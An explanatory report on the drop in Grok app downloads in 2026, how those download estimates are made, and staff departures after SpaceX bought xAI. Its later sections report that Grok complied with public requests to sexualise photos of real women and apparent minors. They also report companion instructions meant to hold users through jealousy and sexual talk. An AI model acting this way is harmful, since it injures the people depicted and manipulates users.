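# Grok's falling downloads and the departures from SpaceXAI in early 2026

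## Grok, xAI and the SpaceX merger

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and makes pictures and short videos. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk started in 2023, released it that November to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026.

AppMagic, a firm that estimates app installs, put downloads of the Grok app at more than 20 million in January 2026 and about 8.3 million in April. Between February and mid-May, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left SpaceXAI, some of them because the company dismissed them. One trend may have caused the other, but the download figures cover only one of the ways people use Grok, and the staff left during a change of owner and the run-up to a very large share sale, either of which could have led people to leave.

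### Two ways to reach Grok

The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus that a US company must file before it sells shares to the public, defines Grok as a "family of frontier models". These are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Most people use "Grok" to mean the chatbot that runs on those models.

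Many people use Grok inside X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. They open Grok there or address it in a reply to a post, and the answer appears within X, so they don't need to install anything new. Others use the Grok app, a separate phone app that works without X. Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025) reports that xAI tested the app in Australia in 2024 and had released it almost everywhere by February 2025. That month xAI also released a new model, Grok 3, and within a week the app had passed one million downloads from Apple's store. On one day it narrowly overtook ChatGPT. A new feature had therefore set off a rush of installations a year before the much larger one in January 2026.

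Grok also has a website, Tesla builds it into cars, and developers can connect their own programs to it. At the end of 2025 xAI added versions for employers, Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, which TechInformed's *SpaceX merges with xAI as FCC reviews orbital data center satellite filing* describes as a push into the workplace.

Download figures for Grok count installs of its separate app, so someone who already has X and asks Grok a dozen questions a day there adds nothing to them. The figures do include people who install the Grok app, try it once and delete it. Social Media Today, a trade news site, made the distinction when it reported the AppMagic figures, referring to "X's separate Grok app". Downloads of the app can fall while use of Grok inside X rises, falls or stays steady.

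The overlap between the two audiences is less clear. Apptopia, another firm that tracks apps, concluded in its *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* that Grok takes some users from X but mostly builds a following of its own. In its prospectus, SpaceX defines a monthly active user as anyone with an account who used Grok or X at least once in 30 days, through a browser or a phone app, and it tries to avoid counting the same person twice. From the filing's figures of 117 million monthly users for Grok and about 550 million for X, Social Media Today inferred that about 21% of X's users use Grok. The true share is probably lower, because under SpaceX's definition the 117 million can include people who use the Grok app and never open X.

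SuperGrok is a subscription to Grok itself, while X Premium is a subscription to X that includes Grok features.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 others, most of them AI researchers. In *X-odus*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, Nolan (2026) includes Musk in a founding team of 12, while other accounts exclude him and refer to 11 co-founders.

On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, paying in shares. Musk controlled both companies, and the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. X had hundreds of millions of users, while xAI's chatbot, Grok, was still new. In its prospectus, SpaceX now explains the purchase by calling X a "foundational distribution and data engine", meaning that X puts Grok in front of people and supplies it with a constant stream of new posts.

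SpaceX then bought xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was about three times the value Musk had given xAI ten months earlier, though no outside buyer tested the price in either deal.

Accounts of the motive differ. Musk presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit, with SpaceX's rockets launching satellites that would run AI models. Sceptics whom Nolan cites pointed out that it also met xAI's need for huge sums to spend on chips and electricity. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, adds that the merger served xAI's investors, who had no public market for their shares and would get one once SpaceX listed. xAI had raised $20 billion only that January, so it was unlikely to run out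 of cash soon, but it still needed capital, and these explanations are compatible.

Because Musk controlled the companies on both sides, SpaceX treated the two purchases as deals "between entities under common control" and recast its accounts for earlier years to include xAI and X. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion for 2025, and those totals include xAI's results even though SpaceX did not yet own it that year. The "AI segment" combines Grok, X and the AI data centres, so its revenue does not show how much Grok alone earns.

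xAI was in the middle of an overhaul when SpaceX took it over. In March 2026 Musk admitted that xAI "was not built right first time around", Social Media Today reported. Gizmodo took another of his remarks that month, about rebuilding "from the foundations up", to refer to Grok rather than the company. The distinction matters because rebuilding a company means replacing people, which retraining a model does not necessarily require.

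Coding was a particular weakness. Some of xAI's own staff were using rival tools such as Anthropic's Claude to code, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). SpaceX made a deal on 21 April that gave it the right to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. It completed the purchase in August.

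On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, a label for SpaceX's AI products, as Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported. The same day, a statement under the new name announced that Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors, would get access to Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The rest of the rebranding continued until July.

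The name SpaceXAI did not last long either. On 4 October, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk agreed to a user's suggestion to rename the unit SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company switched its X account and website to the new name within about ten days. xAI is the correct name for the months in which downloads fell, and SpaceXAI applies only from 6 May.

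### The share sale

SpaceX was preparing to go public throughout this period. Companies may submit a draft prospectus privately to the US securities regulator before publishing one. The cover of SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 30 March, though Axios and Apptopia both date the submission 1 April. SpaceX made the prospectus public on 20 May.

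In its amended prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total. It listed on 12 June and raised that amount, making this the largest initial public offering ever. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, so new shareholders would have little say over how he ran the AI business.

SpaceX's IPO required it to publish figures on Grok's users and on the AI segment's revenue and losses. The filing is much less informative about staff. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, had complained to the regulator that the filing did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the February deal. Public information about the departures comes mainly from journalists and the people who left.

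### The two reports of May 2026

Two pieces of journalism, published within days of each other, set the terms in which others have discussed Grok's decline.

Georgia Wells reported in The Wall Street Journal on 11 May that Grok's downloads had fallen steeply since January and that few consumers or companies had adopted it compared with its rivals. Low (2026) reprinted the report two days later in the blog post *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini*. The report is based on AppMagic's download estimates and two surveys. Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI, and Enterprise Technology Research asked about 500 people what their companies use.

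In mid-May, Theo Wayt reported in The Information, a technology news site, that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok's models had left since SpaceX bought xAI, in addition to every co-founder except Musk. His sources were several unnamed "people with knowledge of the moves".

Neither set of numbers comes from the company, and SpaceX did not respond to the Journal's request for comment. The closest thing to a response is Musk's earlier statement to a court, made in late April during a lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI was "the smallest of the AI companies". As a litigant, he had reason to understate xAI's size, and the remark wasn't about downloads.

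The evidence in the two reports could also be wrong in different ways. AppMagic works from partial data, so its totals may be inaccurate even if the trend is right, while a survey's results depend on who answers. People with knowledge of staff moves may know their own teams well and others badly, and a total that combines layoffs, firings and resignations does not show how many people chose to leave.

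The periods also differ. The Journal compared January with April, while The Information counted from the merger in February, after the January peak, into May.

Three articles cite the same AppMagic estimate of Grok's downloads, so wide coverage has made the figures look better supported than they are. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* and Social Media Today both repeat the numbers without adding a second measurement.

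### Timeline, December 2025 to May 2026

| Date | Grok | Company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sexualised images of real people, made with Grok, spread on X | | Nolan |
| 30 December | xAI introduces Grok Business and Grok Enterprise | | TechInformed |
| January 2026 | Monthly downloads of the Grok app peak | | Wall Street Journal, in Low |
| January | X restricts some Grok functions to paying users | | Social Media Today |
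| January | | xAI raises $20 billion | Asplund |
| 2 February | | SpaceX buys xAI | SpaceX |
| 9–10 February | | Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announce their exits | Nolan |
| March | | Musk says xAI "was not built right" | Social Media Today |
| 30 March | | SpaceX submits a confidential draft prospectus | SpaceX |
| April | Downloads fall to less than half of January's | | Wall Street Journal, in Low |
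| 21 April | | SpaceX secures the right to buy Cursor | Bloomberg |
| 6 May | | Musk announces the name SpaceXAI; Anthropic gets access to Colossus 1 | Xinhua |
| 11 May | The Wall Street Journal reports on Grok's adoption | | Wall Street Journal, in Low |
| Mid-May | | The Information reports on the departures | The Information |
| 20 May | | SpaceX publishes its prospectus | Axios |
| 25 May | Musk says a new Grok model has finished its main training | | Gizmodo |

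## What the download figures measure

Apple and Google don't publish exact download numbers, so the figures of 20 million for January and 8.3 million for April are estimates. App-tracking firms all found a peak in January but disagree about how high it was.

### From store charts to a download estimate

A firm that estimates downloads begins with apps whose downloads it already knows. According to Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*, the developers of more than 225,000 apps share their figures with it. Apptopia also scans Apple's and Google's app stores every hour and records public data from more than 50 countries, such as each app's price, ratings and chart rank.

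The known apps show how chart position relates to downloads. Suppose that on one day in one country, the tenth app on the free chart had 60,000 installs and the twentieth had 40,000. If the developer of the fifteenth app shares no data, that app probably had about 50,000. The real models work on the same principle but use many more variables. The firm repeats the estimate for each store, country and day, then adds the results into a monthly total.

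AppMagic, the source of the Journal's figures, works in a similar way. According to its description on SourceForge, a software directory, it combines public store data with figures from some publishers, then models the apps at the top of the charts.

Appfigures acknowledges in its account of its method that "modeling means making assumptions," and errors can enter at several points. Chart position is relative, so an app can keep its place while its downloads fall if its neighbours' downloads fall too. The model has to infer the true level from nearby apps that share their data, and there are few such apps near the top of the chart, where Grok was in January. Rank may also reflect more than installs, since Apptopia says it depends on how fast an app gains new users and how much existing users use it. If people who already had Grok opened it far more often in January, some of that activity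 could have raised its rank and been counted as downloads. And if Apple or Google changes how it ranks apps, a model fitted to the old charts will give wrong estimates.

Firms need evidence other than downloads to estimate how much people use an app. Apptopia tracks which apps a panel of US consumers open on their devices and for how long. The results depend on who is in the panel. By Apptopia's estimate, 82% of the Grok app's weekly users in the US are men, so a panel with too few men would understate Grok's use.

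AppTweak, which also sells download estimates, considers them most reliable for comparing apps and following trends, and warns against treating them as exact. The technology newsletter Platformer, which doesn't sell estimates, takes a similar view. Its article *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* finds that outside estimates often differ from companies' own numbers but are useful for seeing a platform's basic direction. An estimated fall of more than half would still indicate a decline even if the figures were considerably off, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

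### Four estimates of the January peak

The AppMagic figures reported by Social Media Today give a 58% fall if January's total was exactly 20 million. The site described the fall as "nearly 60%", which would mean January's total was at most about 20.7 million.

Similarweb, a firm that tracks websites and apps, estimated a lower peak than AppMagic. It put downloads of the Grok app at about 10 million in November and 11 million in December, Mordi reported on the small news site Aigazine. Its January estimate was about 16 million, according to Aigazine. If AppMagic's January estimate had also been 16 million, its April figure would represent a fall of 48%.

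Sensor Tower estimated that Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same days of December, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Apptopia estimated a steeper rise over a shorter time. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, cites its figures of around 500,000 downloads a day in late December and close to 1 million in early January.

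A million downloads a day throughout January would total 31 million, about 50% more than AppMagic's total. Either the rush faded well before the end of the month, or Apptopia's estimates run higher than AppMagic's, or both.

AppMagic's two totals leave out February and March. Apptopia's monthly briefs on chatbot apps partly fill the gap, although their download figures for Grok cover only the US. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the brief for April, reports that Grok's downloads fell 13% in March. The September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), describes August as Grok's first month of growth since January, so US downloads did not rise in any month from February to July. They then rose 16.6% to 1.9 million in August, when SpaceXAI released its Grok 4.6 model.

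The choice of period can make the same data look much better. In its study of Grok and X before the share sale, Apptopia reported that Grok's US downloads grew 29% in the first quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter, and called the signs positive. Downloads were already falling by the end of the quarter, but January was strong enough to raise the total.

### How much of the fall was the end of a spike

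The January peak coincided with a wave of sexualised image editing, and downloads would probably have dropped once that wave passed, even if nothing else had gone wrong for Grok. Comparing April's downloads with the level before the peak is a fairer test of the app's appeal.

Suppose that January's total was 20 million and that downloads stayed 72% above December's level all month. December's total would then be 20 million divided by 1.72, or about 11.6 million. Monthly downloads fell by 11.7 million between January and April. About 8.4 million of that fall would have returned them to December's level, and the other 3.3 million, a little over a quarter, would have taken them below it.

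This calculation combines AppMagic's total with Sensor Tower's growth rate and assumes that the pace of the first 19 days lasted until the end of January. If downloads returned to their December rate on 20 January, the month's total was only 44% above December's. December's total would then have been about 13.9 million, and almost half of the later fall would be a drop below that level. Similarweb's estimates fit this second case better, as they show a rise of about 43% from December to January.

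The further loss makes up a larger or smaller share of the fall depending on which Apptopia figure is used. At 500,000 a day, December would have had 15.5 million downloads, and the further loss would make up most of the fall. But that rate comes from late December, when the edited images were already spreading on X, so it probably overstates the month's total. Apptopia's growth rate, a near doubling, implies only about 10 million downloads in December and a much smaller further loss. This probably understates December, because the doubling applies to early January, not to all of January.

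| Assumption about December | Downloads in December | Fall back to December's level | Further loss by April |
|---|---|---|---|
| January ran 72% above December all month | 11.6 million | 8.4 million | 3.3 million (28% of the fall) |
| January ran 72% above December until the 19th, then at the December rate | 13.9 million | 6.1 million | 5.6 million (48%) |
| December had 500,000 downloads a day | 15.5 million | 4.5 million | 7.2 million (62%) |
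| January had twice December's downloads | 10 million | 10 million | 1.7 million (15%) |

The size of the further loss is therefore very uncertain, but April is below December under all four assumptions. All four depend on AppMagic's estimate for April, so if AppMagic undercounted that month, the further loss could shrink or disappear. A general difference in scale between the firms would not have that effect, because AppMagic's January total was about a quarter higher than Similarweb's. Reducing AppMagic's April figure in proportion gives about 6.6 million, compared with the 11 million that Similarweb estimated for December.

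### Downloads and users

Download figures measure installs, but the size of an app's audience also depends on how many people keep using it. An app with 50 million monthly users that loses a fifth of them every month needs 10 million new or returning users a month to stay the same size. If its monthly installs fall from 20 million to 10 million, and everyone who installs it uses it, its audience stops growing but doesn't shrink.

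The more users an app loses each month, the sooner a drop in downloads affects its user numbers. Apptopia estimated that Grok's US churn, the share of users who stop using the app, was 36% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 but still high. If 36% is a monthly rate, an app with 50 million users would need 18 million new or returning users a month to keep that number steady.

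SpaceX's count of 117 million monthly Grok users as of 31 March 2026 includes people without the app. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company distinguishes Grok users from other users of X by the source of their requests to its servers. A person who asked Grok about a single post on X that month counts the same as someone who talks to it every day.

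Aigazine reported that Similarweb estimated just over 60 million monthly users for the Grok app alone in January. If the app had no more than that in March, at least 57 million of SpaceX's 117 million Grok users used it only on X or on the web. Apptopia's data also suggest that much of Grok's use on X involves people who don't have the Grok app. By early 2026, only 5% of X's US users also used the Grok app, whereas about a fifth of SpaceX's combined worldwide audience used Grok in some form. The share of Grok app users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters.

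The 117 million figure can't show whether Grok's audience shrank after January, because it covers only the 30 days from 2 March, after the peak and before April. The combined audience of X and Grok grew from 520 million in December to 550 million in March, according to Social Media Today's reading of the filing. But most of those people use only X, so the total could easily have grown even if Grok lost a modest number of users.

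Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, points out that app data miss companies that connect their own software directly to an AI model. Many businesses prefer to use AI this way.

### Whether use of the app held up

Kantrowitz reported from Apptopia's data that Grok's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the US rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 12.0% that December. It reached 15.2% in January 2026, which Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, described as its highest yet. In February, Grok's US downloads fell, but its number of daily users still rose and its share edged up to 15.3%, so some of January's new users were evidently still using the app.

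In March, Grok's share of the US market dropped to 13.5%. Because that market grew by 5% that month, the drop implies that Grok lost about 7% of its daily US users. Similarweb found a similar decline worldwide a month later, when Grok's average daily users on mobile fell 12%, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Use of Grok's website also declined. Grok ranked second in the world among chatbot apps by daily users in January, but by April it was fifth and had fewer users than at the start of the year.

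The losses then grew. According to Apptopia's July brief, Grok's daily users in the US had fallen 28.2% since April. The number did not rise again until August, and then by only 1.9%.

| Month | Downloads of the Grok app, worldwide | Downloads in the US | Share of US daily chatbot-app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 10 million (Mordi) | | |
| December 2025 | about 11 million (Mordi) | | 12.0% (Kantrowitz) |
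| January 2026 | over 20 million (Social Media Today); about 16 million (Aigazine) | up | 15.2% (Blacker) |
| February | | no growth | 15.3% (Apptopia) |
| March | | down 13% | 13.5% (Apptopia) |
| April | about 8.3 million (Social Media Today) | no growth | |
| May | | no growth | 10.6%, with Meta AI in the market (Apptopia) |
| June | | no growth | 8.7%, with Meta AI in the market (Apptopia) |
| August | | up 16.6%, to 1.9 million (Apptopia) | |

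Grok's shares for May and June overstate its decline, because Apptopia had by then added Meta's chatbot app to the market it measures. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reported that Meta AI had about 15% of daily users in June. Without Meta AI, Grok's share that month would have been roughly 10%, still less than in December.

The people who left were mostly occasional users. In its July brief, Apptopia classified 57% of Grok's users as "high-frequency", the second-highest proportion among the major chatbots, and that proportion had been rising as the number of users fell. The number of SuperGrok subscribers had also grown between December and March. In August, however, average time per user fell 13.5%, while it rose 6.8% across the other chatbots Apptopia follows. Grok's heaviest users, the top 10% by time spent, had cut back for three months in a row, although they still spent longer in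 the app than their counterparts at ChatGPT or Claude.

Use of Grok inside X may still have held steady, since neither the app data nor Similarweb's website figures cover it.

### Rivals' downloads

Grok's downloads began to fall while the rest of the market was still growing. In March, Grok's US downloads dropped 13%, while ChatGPT's rose 8% and Gemini's 7%. Claude's nearly tripled to 7.4 million. Microsoft's Copilot was the other large app whose downloads fell, by 17%. A general loss of interest in chatbots therefore can't explain Grok's decline up to March.

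From April, a wider decline across chatbot apps may have contributed to the fall in Grok's downloads. Daily use of chatbot apps in the US fell 1.5% in April, according to Apptopia's May brief, and was still falling in the summer. By August, combined US downloads of the eight largest apps were 28.3% below their March high. Worldwide, chatbot downloads in July were about 2% lower than a year earlier, the first year-on-year fall Apptopia had recorded.

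Apptopia estimated in its June brief that 11.1% of Grok's users also used Claude in May, nearly three times the proportion in January. It is harder to tell whether this drew people away from Grok. Apptopia compared Grok users' average daily time in the app in the 30 days before and after they installed Claude or ChatGPT, and found that they spent more time in Grok afterwards. But the averages cover only people who opened Grok on a given day, so anyone who stopped using it would have dropped out of the comparison.

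Worldwide, Grok remained far smaller than the market leaders. The American Bazaar cites Sensor Tower estimates of more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, with Grok below 5% of the market at the end of May. Apptopia's figure for Grok's market share that month is about twice as high, but it covers only the US and counts daily users of phone apps.

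A steep drop in downloads after a surge is not unusual. Claude's US downloads fell 57% between March and August, to 3.2 million, almost the same percentage as Grok's worldwide fall from January to April. But Claude's August total was still above its February level of roughly 2.5 million, while Grok's April downloads were lower than before its surge began.

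## How image editing lifted downloads in January 2026

Before image editing reached X in December 2025, Musk had spent months pressing xAI to get people to use Grok more. Siddiqui and colleagues based this account on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of them spoke anonymously, and neither company responded to detailed questions.

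### The push for usage in 2025

After leaving his US government role in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He repeatedly used meetings to promote a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. The measure rewards long conversations, and people talk longest to a chatbot they feel attached to. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an AI companion drawn in the style of Japanese animation. The source code of Grok's website included Ani's instructions, which called for jealousy, possessiveness and sexual talk. Instructions for the other companions also stressed holding the user's attention for as long as possible.

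xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material at about the same time. It had originally advised several teams to skip such material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed. One person who worked on the image generator said it had become acceptable to label AI-made nudes, a step in training the model. The same person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time, though this was an impression and not a count.

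Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters offered little protection because they mostly caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a newly edited picture. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, while rivals had dozens.

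Virginia's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product". But AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) notes that this suit and a similar one from Oregon draw heavily on news investigations, so they add little independent evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues describe no document that ties the rules on images to a target for downloads, but their reporting does show that xAI wanted more use and treated sexual content as one way to get it.

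### How editing reached every X account

xAI launched Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video, in August 2025. The tool had a "spicy" mode for sexual content. It was then a separate product that put some obstacles in the way of using real photos, according to Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter from the Consumer Federation of America. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit against X, xAI and SpaceX, alleges that sexual images of people who had not consented increased after xAI made the service free that month. The city says they then multiplied after 17 November, when the new Grok 4.1 model brought better editing.

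In December 2025 xAI added image editing to X. Musk advertised the feature on 25 December. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) described an "Edit Image" button on pictures in X that let anyone change someone else's photo by typing a request. X did not notify the person who had posted the photo, and nobody could opt out. The Independent gives 29 December as the launch date, so the button may not have reached everyone at once.

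Users could also request an edit by mentioning Grok's account in a reply to someone's photo, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this made abuse much easier. Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person used to have to find a specialised tool and a photo of the target, make the image in private, and then find somewhere to post it. On X the photo and the tool were already in the same place, and making the image also published it. Everyone reading the thread could see that Grok had complied, which encouraged others to try.

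AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. People routinely called on Grok under other people's posts. About 95% of the 50,000 posts, which included ordinary questions as well as image requests, were replies, and nearly all of those were replies to someone else.

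Musk joined in on 31 December, posting a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that the trend began with famous people and quickly spread to private ones. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

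The City of Baltimore argues that Musk's posts served as marketing for the feature. They probably added to the surge, but the button was only days old and its use might have grown quickly anyway. Grok could already undress people in June 2025, when a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views, but the Grok app stayed dozens of places below ChatGPT in the store charts for months afterwards. By the end of December, editing had become much easier and more visible, and Musk was joking about it.

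Most of the people in the edited pictures were women. Bouchaud could identify public figures in only 6% of the images, so the great majority probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. In several cases teenage girls had posted harmless pictures of themselves, and men replied by having Grok sexualise the pictures. One woman wrote on 5 January that she had never given permission for a sexualised image of her and demanded its removal. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which victims described isolation and lasting damage to their social lives, harm that doesn't depend on whether viewers believe the picture is real.

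### Two estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X. According to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaling that result up to all the images gives a total of 3,002,712.

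The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and the same multiplication gives an estimate of 23,338. This second estimate is much less precise. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point either way. But the count of 101 could easily have been 20 higher or lower, so chance alone gives the estimate for children a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

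The count may also include classification errors. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the sorting as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Human review matters because an AI model can greatly overcount. When Fontana and colleagues used one to look for nonconsensual sexual images in a later set of Grok conversations, a person checked the 2,643 cases it flagged and rejected 42% of them. Their definition was stricter than CCDH's, so the same error rate may not apply. People and software also have difficulty judging age from a picture.

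CCDH used a broad definition that included images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's joke picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised images, most of them probably nonconsensual, rather than of victims.

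Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other identified sexual images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images met both conditions. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January gives 1.8 million.

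The figures of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because CCDH included men and children, while the Times counted only women. The Independent reports that CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, close to the Times's minimum. CCDH also covered two more days, but they came before the surge and added only about 200,000 images of any kind. The two groups used different samples and software but reached nearly the same number of sexualised images of women, which makes a large error in either figure less likely.

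| Source | Period | Images examined | Counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

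Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. Oh's figure may be lower because it covers only one day, uses a narrower definition or comes from a less complete collection. At either rate, sexualised images were a large part of Grok's public output.

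### Replies from Musk and xAI

xAI answered reporters' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Grok's account on X was more apologetic and acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. It is unclear whether anyone at the company approved that admission. Another of the account's replies about images of minors, which the City of Baltimore quotes in full, ends with a count of its own characters, a sign that the chatbot wrote it.

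Musk first treated the pictures as a joke. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Ulea's *Grok under fire for generating sexually explicit deepfakes of women and minors*. X's safety account repeated the warning and promised to remove illegal material and suspend those responsible. In mid-January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, adding "Literally zero", Sherwood News reported. His denial is consistent with CCDH's estimate, which includes children in underwear or swimwear.

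Musk also blamed "adversarial hacking" for unexpected results and said xAI fixed such bugs at once. People did try to get around safeguards, but that doesn't explain the main wave, when Grok granted plain requests in public for days. Winters wrote that the images resulted from foreseeable decisions by people at the company, not from a chatbot acting by itself.

In November 2026 the company, by then renamed SpaceXSI, said that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. The statement that AsiaOne quotes does not address the claim that weak safeguards were a way to gain users.

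### The match with downloads

On 26 December the Grok app ranked 44th in Apple's US store and 62nd on Google Play. About two weeks later it was 4th and 13th (Molla, *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*). It also led the download charts in Japan and France (Somatirtha, *Grok Tops App Charts in Japan and France Amid Deepfake Probes*). Estimated daily downloads doubled during the same two weeks, and Kantrowitz linked the increase to the news that Grok would undress people on request.

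In a post that Siddiqui and colleagues quote, Musk boasted that the app was reaching first place in Apple's store in country after country. He credited Grok's up-to-date information and said that heavy use was slowing its responses. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that X had just had its highest engagement ever. Bier didn't mention the images, and other news could also have brought people to X that week.

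The timing is consistent with image editing lifting downloads, but the data are too coarse to show whether the climb began with the new button, with Musk's posts on 31 December or with the press coverage that followed. The chart positions come from two moments about two weeks apart, and the download estimates compare "late December" with "early January". Daily figures for each country would help, because the image editing and the news about it spread at different times in different places.

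### Other explanations for the peak

The gain many apps see in January, when people try out new phones and habits, accounts for little of Grok's rise. *Another Billion Dollar Month* (Ariel, 2026), an analysis for Appfigures, reports that combined downloads of the world's ten most downloaded apps grew only 6% that month. Grok's downloads grew about 43%, by Similarweb's estimate. Chatbots may have done better than other apps, since ChatGPT had its biggest month ever, but ChatGPT had also just received a new model.

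Grok's downloads were already growing before the scandal. Mordi reports from Similarweb's data that they rose 11.7% from November to December, the third monthly increase in a row. At that pace, they would have risen from about 11 million in December to 12.3 million in January. Similarweb estimated 16 million for January, so the existing trend explains only about a quarter of the increase. The trend's share may be even smaller, because December's total includes the first days of the editing wave.

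A new model can also cause a surge in downloads, as Grok 3 did in February 2025. But Grok 4.1 came out in mid-November, and the app was still in 44th place almost six weeks later. Grok 4.1 may have helped indirectly by making Grok better at editing pictures.

News coverage is harder to separate from the scandal, because the scandal produced it. From the first days of January, newspapers and broadcasters in many countries described what Grok could do. Some readers probably installed the app to make sexual images themselves, and others because they were curious about a chatbot in the news. The download figures include both groups without separating them. Not everyone who came for the editing wanted sexual images, since nearly half of the images in Bouchaud's sample did not show people in minimal clothing.

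The most serious objection is that people didn't need the Grok app to take part. The images that researchers counted were all on X, where editing was free until 8 January. If people wanted only to copy what they saw there, Grok use within X should have risen without affecting app downloads.

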